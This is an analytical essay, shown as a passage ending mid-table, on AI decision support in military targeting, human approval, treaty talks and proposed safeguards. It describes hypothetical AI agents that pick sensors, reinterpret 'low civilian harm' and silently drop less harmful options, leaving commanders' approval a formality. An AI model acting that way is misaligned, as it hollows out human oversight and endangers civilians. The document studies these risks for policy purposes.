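An officer with half an hour can study everything in her file and still miss what somebody left out of it. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander. He says the commander then approves the only option shown instead of choosing among several.

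He insists that this is not automation bias. Suppose the officer's screen lists the communications room and the relay mast on the hillside, and she picks the room because the software ranked it higher. She has given the ranking too much weight, and training might help her. If the software instead discarded the mast because its signal score fell below a cut-off, she has made no such mistake, and being more sceptical would not put the mast back on her screen.

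Talbert acknowledges that his historical example is a case of automation bias. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence missiles had human observations that conflicted with automated threat classifications, but they trusted the classifications. This contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

His own experience comes closer. In a training exercise he played on the enemy side, whose AI system was watching hotel cameras for a member of the other team. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system rated that camera's feed as unpromising and pushed others to the top of the screen. An analyst rewound the footage only when another sensor suggested that the man had gone, and then recognised his uneven walk. The software had worked as designed. The analyst was able to find the footage it had ranked low because a separate source contradicted the screen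 and the raw footage still existed.

An enemy can also learn what the filter ignores. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from the real guns and the attacking side lost about half its force. In the apartment case, an armed group that knew the tool looked for heavy radio traffic could put a noisy transmitter in an apartment building and run its operations from somewhere quiet. These are anecdotes, and Talbert presents the hotel episode as an illustration rather than proof. But the argument doesn't depend on them, because reviewers can't find what the filter left out by studying its list more closely.

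Checking the options that the software discards is possible but laborious. Suppose the software evaluates 1,000 combinations of target, weapon and hour, shows the officer 20 and drops 980, of which ten would have killed fewer civilians for the same gain. If a colleague inspects 50 of the discards at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 40 per cent. The check also requires the army to have kept the discards. Just Security cites a 2021 report that the Israeli military had not preserved its records of targets that analysts examined and rejected, which left developers without examples to teach an algorithm what to reject.

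### When an AI agent does the filtering

The filters in those examples apply criteria that people set in advance. An AI agent, here a system built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal, can work out its own criteria as it goes. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this makes human approval largely ineffective at the end of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Her main concern is data fusion, the stage where staff or software combine drone video, intercepts, radar and reports into one picture.

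She expects armies to want agents for this work because older software needs tidy inputs and goals that programmers set in advance. A commander could tell an agent in plain words that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. The agent could then search all the feeds and find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful and also move decisions away from people. In the apartment case, the officer might ask an agent to find whatever is directing the dawn attack and propose a strike with low civilian harm.

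- *Initiative.* The agent decides which sensors to use and when it knows enough. It sends the only free drone over the apartment building, so nobody looks at the hillside.
- *Interpretation.* The agent decides what words and data mean. It takes "low civilian harm" to mean fewer than ten deaths.
- *Goal-oriented behaviour.* The agent breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them. When the drone runs short of fuel, confirming the radio comes before counting the residents.
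- *Dynamic memory.* The agent uses what happened earlier. Last week phone counts proved reliable in another district, so it accepts one here without a second source.

Each of these choices has moral weight, but the officer made none of them and sees only one building, one bomb and an estimate of nine deaths.

Davidovic's modest minimum is that human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies what happened. How the intelligence was processed largely explains why an army struck one target and not another, so if an AI agent did the processing, she argues, a person's sign-off explains very little.

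She answers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they build and test the agent. She accepts that human judgement need not enter at every step, but thinks it can be too remote from what the agent does. An agent that rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on its own memory may do things that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to follow, so supervisors would need more AI tools to watch it. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected rather than whether to bomb the building.

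The last objection is that an officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer told the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but left out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but she made the mistake because the police officer withheld the video.

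It is unclear whether armies already use agents this way. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the US company Anduril, but finds no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promised agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its innovation unit offered a 100-million-dollar prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

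### Do human staffs do the same?

The prosecutor analogy has a problem, because the police officer in it is human. Commanders have always reasoned from material that someone else selected. If a tired analyst leaves the mast out of the file, the commander is as unaware of it as if an AI agent had left it out. Davidovic's argument would therefore seem to count against every large headquarters in history.

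Her own standard offers a partial solution. When the analyst drops the mast, a person's judgement still explains the result, even though it isn't the officer's. The law binds planners too, so it covers the analyst, and an investigator can ask him why he did it. When an agent drops the mast, the officer knows just as little, and there may be no person further up whose judgement explains the result.

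The argument combines two complaints, and only the second is specific to AI agents. The first, that the approver judges only what others give her, applies equally to human staff. The second is that nobody judged what she wasn't given. This complaint is weaker if a person set the agent's important criteria, for instance by defining "low civilian harm" in writing, and checked how the agent applied them.

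Agents could even leave a better record of their decisions than people do. An army can log every search an agent ran and every option it dropped, while an analyst may not remember by morning why he passed over the mast. The agent's written reasons may not be what caused its choice, but a list of the options it dropped is useful even without reliable reasons. But with a human staff, the officer can call someone at 1.20 a.m. who knows the district and has doubts he didn't write down.

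Davidovic also underrates how much an approver's judgement can still explain. Suppose two officers receive the same 100 files from an agent, and one approves 90 while the other approves 40. The difference of 50 strikes comes entirely from the officers' judgement. But their judgement doesn't explain why the agent produced those 100 files and not others.

The proportionality rule requires an officer to judge whether bombing the flat is justified compared with doing nothing, and an officer with a sound file can do that. Precautions in attack also require the officer to consider striking the mast instead, which is impossible if they have never heard of it. The agent therefore most directly threatens the duty to look for less harmful options. It also threatens the proportionality judgement when its choices affect the figures, for example when it accepts a bad phone count.

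A good prosecutor would also have asked about what the file left out, such as where the suspect was that night. Approval becomes ineffective when the approver cannot find out what is missing, and whether the approver can do so depends on time, staff and access as well as on the software. Davidovic's argument is strong where an agent works so fast, and on so much data, that no question from the officer could uncover the missing information before the strike. She does not extend the argument to all military AI, and thinks, for example, that human involvement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software. She considers a ban on agents in data fusion unrealistic, and warns that relying on a signature as "window-dressing" distracts from testing and technical limits.

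### Where does the saved time go?

One hope is that machines will take over the searching and leave people more time to think. Lauren Kahn, who also led the study of West Point cadets, writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that AI could "in a perfect world" let users spend more time on higher-level choices, including compliance with the law of war. Kahn also notes that having a person operate a machine does not automatically make it safer. For example, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

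The catapult example supports automating tasks that have a measurable right answer, such as matching radar tracks, but gives little support for automating the judgement of whether nine deaths are excessive. This is compatible with Kahn's point, since people could use the time saved on radar tracks to make that judgement.

Others make similar claims for particular uses. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) presents Megan Ezekannagha's argument that properly used AI can speed up the response to enemy artillery and strengthen legal compliance by helping to validate targets better. Talbert also reports that the US Air Force has tested tools that shorten timelines and still focus human judgement by showing people the right cues. Just Security, otherwise severely critical of AI in Gaza, argues that armies should use the time AI saves for tactical pauses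 and closer review.

When a tool shortens the preparation of target files, a staff can use the time saved to handle more targets, review each one for longer, or do some of both, depending on the commander's priorities. A staff with 160 working hours a day that needs eight hours to prepare each file can handle 20 targets. If a new tool cuts preparation to one hour, the staff could handle 160 targets with no further review, 80 with an hour of review each, or the same 20 with seven hours of review each.

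Armies' public statements suggest that they mostly use AI to process more targets rather than to spend longer on each one. Kochavi and the officers who briefed The Jerusalem Post measured success in targets per day. Kahn and colleagues write that faster work with Maven is a key part of how US forces could attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short period. Before that war, the Pentagon had cut the teams that study civilian surroundings. However, the Post also reports that the IDF believes its standards are higher than ever, and that staff recheck a target close to the time of attack. Public statements are also a skewed sample, because an air force that used a new tool to spend longer on each strike would have less to announce.

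The software's logs would provide better evidence. An army could introduce a tool in half of its headquarters and compare them with the rest for a few months. If preparation falls from eight hours to one, review stays at five minutes and the number of strikes rises, the army has used the saved time to carry out more strikes. Longer reviews would be encouraging but not enough, because a file can sit open on a screen while the officer does something else. It would help to count how often officers asked for another option, sent a file back or changed the weapon. A fall in refusals would still be ambiguous, since better preparation could mean that fewer bad files reach the officers. To find out, the army could add a few flawed files to the queue in both groups, as researchers could in an exercise, and see which group catches more of them.

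## What do current rules require of human judgement?

As of November 2026, no treaty deals specifically with AI decision support or sets a minimum time for reviewing a strike. An army that uses AI to approve more strikes, instead of examining each one for longer, therefore breaks no rule written for such tools. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons rather than decision support, and many of the official phrases about human judgement come from those talks.

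| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover a tool that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (precautions and proportionality) | Binding on parties; core duties also bind other states through customary law | Yes, because it applies to people whatever tools they use |
| UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons (2026) | Not binding | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal policy of the US military | Only if the tool is part of a weapon system |
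| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not binding | Yes |
| Documents from the REAIM summits on military AI | Not binding | Yes |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (review of new weapons) | Binding on parties | Disputed |

Some Israeli soldiers described 20-second approvals. These are a useful test of the rules, because a rule that permits them does little to prevent approval that is only a formality.

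### Can an army create its own time pressure?

Article 57 sets no time limit, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. A 1996 treaty on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. An army could therefore argue that it had only 20 seconds available.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on decision support, Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse its failure to take precautions.

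The argument needs a limit, because commanders can have good reasons for the pace they choose. If the officer in the apartment case strikes before dawn to stop an assault, the enemy has set her deadline. If she strikes early for surprise, she has set it herself, but it still serves this attack. Her colleague had a minute per file because his headquarters gave him five files and no help. His lack of time served to increase the army's output, and more staff would have fixed it, so it is a much weaker excuse.

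A 20-second sign-off can still be lawful under Article 57 if other people have already verified the target and weighed the harm. It does not comply if everyone earlier in the process assumed that the officer would weigh the harm. The law is therefore stricter than its lack of a time requirement suggests, but an outsider can apply it only with access to the file.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

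The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. A group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement between 2024 and 2026.

The CCW GGE's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They said that existing law did not require the stricter wording and that it could restrict legitimate military capabilities.

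At the last session, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer describes the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records why some states wanted this. Israel feared that readers would take the earlier wording to mean that a person must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that people must keep the judgement that the law requires. Greece accepted the new order because it read the text as still giving control to humans.

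The group adopted its report by consensus in early September. The chair's later summary and Turkey's statement on the final day both use the new order. The deletions around the phrase matter more than its exact wording. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it.

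An earlier draft had given the human role more content. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, Bonnie Docherty listed four parts of the paragraph on human judgement:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use is lawful and ethical
- limits on matters such as the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
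- an assurance that only a person can change the targets and the mission's parameters
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

If states applied this list to decision support, a 20-second approval would easily meet the last three parts. An army could limit the area and the number of strikes, let only people change the target list, and keep a cancel button. The first part is harder to meet, since a person who has 20 seconds and no information about the residents cannot assess proportionality. But a lenient reader could argue that the chain of command as a whole could.

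### Who chose the target?

The apartment tool falls outside the UN text because it cannot attack anything. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. A system that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention is covered even if its designers intended it mainly for something else.

He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". This means targets that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a class, such as "artillery", and the system identifies which objects belong to it.

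The distinction depends on a human choice that may involve very little thought. Suppose software picks the apartment building, an officer confirms it in 20 seconds, and a guided bomb flies to that address. The bomb is not an autonomous weapon, because a person formally chose its target. The chair set no minimum amount of thought for determining a target, so formal approval could be enough to keep the attack outside the text's scope.

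The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An apartment building becomes a military objective only through its use, so the proposal would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it but would still let an officer do so on the advice of an AI tool.

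The ICRC's reason is that an object's use can change. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians when the weapon detects it. Decision support has the same problem when its data is old, as happened with the school at Minab. A person who approves the strike can notice the change, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but only if that person has current information and time to look at it.

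### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from a month earlier in which 163 states had asked for negotiations.

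The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. If the expert group produces a treaty by 2028, even a strong one, it will concern autonomous weapons, so an officer who approves strikes from a list made by software will need some other rule.

### Promises that do cover advice

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. Its supporters promise to train the people who use or approve AI capabilities so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. This fits the officer's situation well. But an army could keep this promise by giving her colleague an excellent course on automation bias, then allow him only one minute per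 file, which would make it almost impossible for him to apply what he had learned.

The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) have produced similar commitments. The 2024 document from Seoul calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI. Someone who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male is involved, and each government is left to decide whether that involvement is "appropriate". At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

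In June 2026, states and other organisations met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The exchanges could include decision support, but they create no legal duties. In its briefing, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. Its conditions included keeping the speed and scale of operations within users' "cognitive capacities". Approving an unfamiliar apartment building as a target in 20 seconds would clearly fail that test, but the test is a campaigners' proposal and binds no government.

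The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), published in the same month, also discusses how the law of war applies to both autonomous weapons and decision support, as well as to cyber operations. The ICRC warns there that AI and other new technologies often increase the risks to civilians, so it is more sceptical than governments that present AI as a way to reduce harm.

### American and British policy

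The best-known national rule is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that point out or rank possible targets for an operator. The directive applies only to weapon systems.

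Whether the directive applies to an algorithm can therefore depend on where it is used. An algorithm that highlights a vehicle on the screen of an armed drone is part of a weapon system, so the directive applies. The directive probably does not apply when the same algorithm ranks that vehicle in a headquarters database, although the ranking may have more influence on the eventual strike.

Even where the directive applies, its requirement is about how the system is designed. A screen that lets the operator open the intelligence file "allows" judgement, even if the operator has no time to open it. US officials have also explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. So a 20-second approval would not by itself show that the designers had broken the rule.

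The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also cover decision support. They call on personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. The principles at least address officers as well as engineers, but they too rely on the word "appropriate," which can be interpreted broadly.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed and freedom of action. It ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits. Some senators want Congress to regulate how the department develops and uses AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) describe these efforts in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

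Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" only in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so this requirement does not cover the apartment tool. The policy also calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" over all AI-enabled systems, but an army could meet this principle by defining the means as a signature.

The British debate has become more practical since the army tested ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, in Estonia in 2025. The Ministry of Defence said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch notes reports that a person still approves attacks but that officials have not ruled out more autonomy later. The weaker general principle applies while that person stays, however briefly they look at each target. If Britain removed them, ASGARD would need to meet the rule on weapons.

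### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public dispute with Claude's maker, Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the military's use of its models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon held that the law and the government should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

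The Pentagon had a reasonable point about democratic authority, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But an elected government can be wrong about reliability, and Anthropic knows its models' weaknesses better than most customers do.

On decision support, though, the two sides were closer than the dispute suggested. Anthropic's restriction covered weapons that take people out of the decision. It allowed Claude to help staff find and rank targets as long as a person made the final choice, and the US military reportedly used Claude this way in Iran within days of the break. A 20-second approval would satisfy the company's restriction on autonomous weapons. Whether it was a "lawful use" under Article 57 would depend on what the officer and her staff actually did.

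### Must lawyers review software that only advises?

A state could catch some of these problems before any officer uses the tool. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states that develop or acquire "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* that the duty of legal review can extend to AI systems that do no damage themselves but affect how a military uses force. Decision-support software is plainly not a weapon in the ordinary sense. One can argue against her that it is not a means of warfare either, because it injures nobody, and that an army doesn't ask lawyers to review every map or spreadsheet.

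Klonowska's approach fits the purpose of the article better, because a flawed way of counting residents can affect every strike. But it is unclear how far the approach should extend, since weather forecasts also affect strikes. A tool that nominates targets or estimates civilian deaths is much closer to the decision than a weather forecast, because its output is one of the things the officer must weigh.

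The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons as a guide to which AI tools need a legal review, and considers when a learning system needs a new one. The second question matters for a model that estimates who lives where, because developers may retrain it after the lawyers have finished their review.

Even a mandatory legal review of a tool could miss that officers' approval of its estimates is only a formality. Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 casualty forecasts are badly wrong. Officers with half an hour per file catch 45 of them, so the army acts on five. With 20 seconds per file, officers using the same software catch only five, and the army acts on 45. Lawyers could approve the tool in good faith on the assumption that officers will have half an hour per file, and a headquarters could then give them 20 seconds. A review can assess human judgement only if it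 covers the officers' working conditions as well as the software.

Many states could also avoid legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The UN expert group's text includes these reviews, but Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

### Why governments prefer vague wording

Some of the reasons for flexible wording are good. Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system facing missiles that arrive within seconds. A person could not usefully intervene in each engagement, so a rule requiring constant control would either forbid the system or force people to pretend they were controlling it. Canada argued that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, and that the circumstances should determine which is needed.

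Other governments say that new rules are unnecessary. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Turkey denied that the words "control and human judgment" create any new legal standard. Competition also discourages new rules. The Pentagon titled its January strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has little reason to accept limits that they might ignore.

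Critics reply that flexible safeguards can become optional. Bangladesh warned the expert group against human involvement that was "merely remote or procedural", and objected that wording such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Austria feared many different national interpretations. Human Rights Watch similarly complains that the abstract language of the declarations on "responsible" military AI may obscure duties that states already have. China's position shows how this can happen. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, it remains rhetorically committed to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

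The air-defence example shows that a rule should not prescribe the same method of control for every attack, but this justifies less vagueness than governments claim. A rule could still specify the result, and it could allow less latitude for a strike planned hours in advance on an apartment building than for a shot at an incoming missile.

The ICRC told the expert group that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". Singapore's air defences and Canada's indirect control could both meet that standard. If the standard were applied to decision support, it would be hard to argue that an approver who does not know that 36 people are in the building meets it.

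## Which safeguards would make approval more than a formality?

Even if a rule required the approver to know about the 36 people in the apartment building, she would need a procedure for finding out. Lawyers and legislators have proposed several, and research on human error suggests others. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on officers who decide on real strikes.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Evidence so far |
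|---|---|---|
| The commander records a view before seeing the forecast | Anchoring on the machine's number | Experiments in other fields |
| Forecasts appear as ranges with sources | A single figure hides doubt | One military experiment on added detail, none on ranges |
| The approver writes reasons that the output lacks | Signing without thinking | Argument only |
| The screen shows less harmful options | Options missing from the file | Argument only |
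| Hidden test files | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch | Routine use in airport screening |
| Minimum review times and daily caps | Haste | Argument only |
| Logs of what AI contributed | Investigators cannot trace errors | Argument only |
| Counting the same harms before and after a strike | Nobody checks the forecasts | Argument only |
| Training on past cases | Uneven standards and fading skill | Indirect evidence from medicine |
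| Error limits built into the system | Wrong targets reach the officer | Argument and worked examples |
| A second source that AI did not produce alone | Nothing contradicts the machine | Argument only |
| A presumption against AI-assisted strikes above a fixed level of harm | The number of lawful but deadly strikes grows | Argument only |

### Before the forecast appears

Dorsey counts anchoring among the risks of an early casualty estimate. One remedy is to hide the estimate until the officer has recorded her own judgement. She reads about the radio, the dawn assault and the building, then writes down what she expects to gain and how much civilian harm she would tolerate. For example, she might accept five deaths if two sources confirm the time of the assault, and none if only one does. She then sees the forecast of three deaths on the screen.

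In experiments outside the military, people who commit to an answer before seeing a machine's advice tend to follow its mistakes less often, though they also tend to dislike the procedure. Setting a limit before seeing the forecast would take an officer a few minutes per file. The main danger is that she anchors on her own number. If she has written five, she may treat a forecast of three as permission and stop looking for a smaller bomb, even though the law requires her to look for one however much harm she would tolerate. She should use her limit only as a reason to refuse. A hurried officer could also write 20 every time, so that few forecasts exceed it. Auditors could spot this, because an honest limit should rise and fall with the value of the target.

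A range of expected deaths can leave out uncertainty about how many people are in the building. Suppose the bomb would kill between a sixth and a third of them. With 12 people inside, the range is two to four deaths, and with 36 it is six to 12. An officer who sees "2–4" learns about the uncertainty in the blast but not in the number of residents, so her range leaves out what will probably happen. The screen needs to show the source and date of the resident count beside the range. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detail about sources closed the gap in approvals between human and machine intelligence, but that does not show that people judged better.

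Ranges take analysts longer to prepare, and analysts who fear blame can write "0–40", which protects them from being wrong but is too wide to be useful. An army that investigates its strikes can check for this. If analysts say that nine out of ten death tolls will fall within their ranges, about one in ten should fall outside, and if none do, the ranges are too wide.

### Reasons and alternatives

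Another proposal would require the approver to write at least one reason she could not have copied from the screen, such as a fact she checked or a harm the tool left out. This takes about five minutes and is aimed at officers who can say only what the tool recommended. The obvious way to evade this requirement is to use a stock phrase. "The military advantage outweighs the expected harm" would fit any strike, and a language model could produce a more convincing version in seconds.

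An auditor could test for stock phrases by taking ten strike files, removing the addresses from the officers' written reasons and trying to match each set of reasons to its file. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the auditor does no better than that, the officers have not written about the particular strikes they were reviewing.

The screen could also show options with less expected harm, including some that the software had ranked too low to display. This addresses the case where the software never shows the officer the relay mast. But a list of options can also mislead, because a bomb that would kill nine people looks restrained if the staff puts it next to one that would kill 40. An army would learn more from counting how often officers switch to a less harmful option than from counting how many options they see.

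An article in War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the staff prepares the strike. It could also find precedents and warn of problems with coalition partners. As an example of a strategic objection, the article describes a commander who could lawfully be killed but whose death would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether the force could strike and a policy adviser asks whether it should. Damage to the talks does not count as civilian harm under the proportionality rule, but it is a good reason to refuse the strike, and a targeting tool may have no place to record it.

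The article argues for the red team without testing it, and acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The red team may also miss errors in data that both systems share. If both rely on the pre-war count of residents, the red team will find nothing wrong with a forecast of three. And if it raises five objections to every strike, officers will soon learn to click past them.

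### Testing the reviewers

Hidden test files could show whether officers catch bad estimates, which none of these changes to the screen reveals. Staff would add a file with a known error, such as an outdated resident count, to the queue and record whether the officer noticed. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

An officer who spends half an hour on each file reviews 16 in an eight-hour shift, so one test file per shift would take about 6 per cent of her time. If she caught 12 errors in 20 tests, her measured rate would be 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If ten officers took 20 tests each and caught 120 of the 200 errors, the headquarters could narrow the range to roughly 53 to 67 per cent, which is precise enough to judge a procedure, though not an individual officer.

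The tests also need files without errors, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. Somebody might approve a fake target, so the file should describe a building that does not exist, and the software must stop the file before it reaches an aircraft. A commander who wants a good score can have the staff plant obvious mistakes. An outside body could choose the errors instead, preferably from strikes that went wrong, but the tests would still cover only known kinds of error.

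### Time limits and records

A minimum review time would lock the approve button for, say, 20 minutes, and a daily cap would limit how many strikes one officer could approve. Dorsey wants armies to build pauses for legal judgement into their procedures instead of removing them. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, although several reviewers working at once would each have longer.

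The main objection concerns urgent strikes. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that a rigid requirement for real-time approval could increase civilian and American deaths and weaken deterrence. This worry is much more serious when the target is a squad about to fire a missile than when it is a building that has been on the list for months. An exemption for urgent strikes would address the objection, but commanders could then call every strike urgent. Recording the reason and the date when each target joined the list would expose this. If most "urgent" targets had been listed for weeks, commanders would be routinely using the exemption instead of following the rule.

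Locking the approval button for a set time gives officers time to judge, but it does not ensure that they read what they are approving. The hidden tests are needed to find out whether they use the time. A cap can also become a quota, the risk that Schmitt saw in Israel's short-lived daily limit on endangered civilians.

Logs would help investigators in cases like al-Rawi's, where the US military could not say whether AI had played a part. A useful log would record the model's version, the age of its data, the options it dropped and any changes the officer made. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act in June 2026. The bill would require records of decisions and target selection for review after an attack, require a new review when an AI system changes significantly, and protect personnel who report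 misuse or safety concerns. Reviewers could use the records to trace a bad strike to a bad estimate, which analysts might report earlier if they were protected.

But Schiff's bill concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only advises a headquarters. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the Senate's draft defence bill includes a repository for incidents in which AI systems break down. If Palantir is right that its software worked as designed before the Minab strike, staff might not have recorded that strike there. The repository should include harmful decisions that involved AI, whether or not the AI malfunctioned.

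Keeping logs takes much less work than reading them. War on the Rocks points to a review that reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed before a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021. If an army stores millions of log entries but never conducts such a review, approval remains a formality.

### Counting the same harms twice

Dorsey wants the assessment after each strike to inform the next proportionality judgement. She argues that armies should estimate the same kinds of civilian harm before an attack as they measure afterwards. If analysts forecast deaths, injuries and lost electricity, investigators should look for all three. When forecasts are repeatedly too low in districts with displaced families, staff can correct the resident counts there.

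The proposal addresses what may be the most basic weakness of casualty forecasts, that hardly anyone checks them. Checking is difficult because investigators often cannot reach the site, and it takes staff away from preparing new strikes. Dorsey suggests working with non-governmental organisations and using reports from the affected communities. An army could investigate a random sample of strikes, such as 30 of every 300, because investigating only those that draw complaints would overstate the average harm.

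When staff check forecasts against outcomes, they must enter "unknown" if they do not know how many people died. Otherwise the check could do more damage than no check at all. Suppose a model forecasts three deaths for each of three strikes, and each strike kills nine people. Investigators reach one site and find nine bodies, but they see the other two only as rubble on a video and record zero deaths for each. The recorded average is three, so the forecasts look perfect. If engineers then retrain the model on these records, they will reinforce its underestimates.

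Findings of this kind would also make good teaching material. Dorsey recommends training officers to reason by comparing cases with past ones, and repeating the training for as long as an army uses the tool, because commanders who always follow a machine's advice may lose the ability to judge without it. She cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect in commanders.

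In such a course, officers could read the file as it stood before an old strike, decide whether to approve it, and then compare their reasons. The instructor should reveal the death toll last, if at all, because the law judges a commander on what she could have known, and a reckless strike may have killed nobody by luck. The choice of cases also matters, because officers will learn to defend strikes if the army teaches only those its lawyers defended.

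### Precautions built into the system

Most of these safeguards rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, looks for ways to prevent those mistakes earlier. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, including when an army chooses a system and sets its parameters. He addresses whether a target is lawful, not whether the harm is excessive. He uses the published account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming it is accurate.

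A system like the reported Lavender looks for proxy features, which often go with membership of an armed group but do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is a strong proxy and frequently changing phones is a weak one, though several weak proxies together may be strong. The army decides which proxies to use and how closely a person must match them before the system flags him.

In Wolf's example, someone who matches the full profile has a 99 per cent chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters match it. If the army accepts partial matches, it finds more fighters but also wrongly flags more civilians. The table adds invented figures for a population that includes 1,000 fighters.

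| Match required | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
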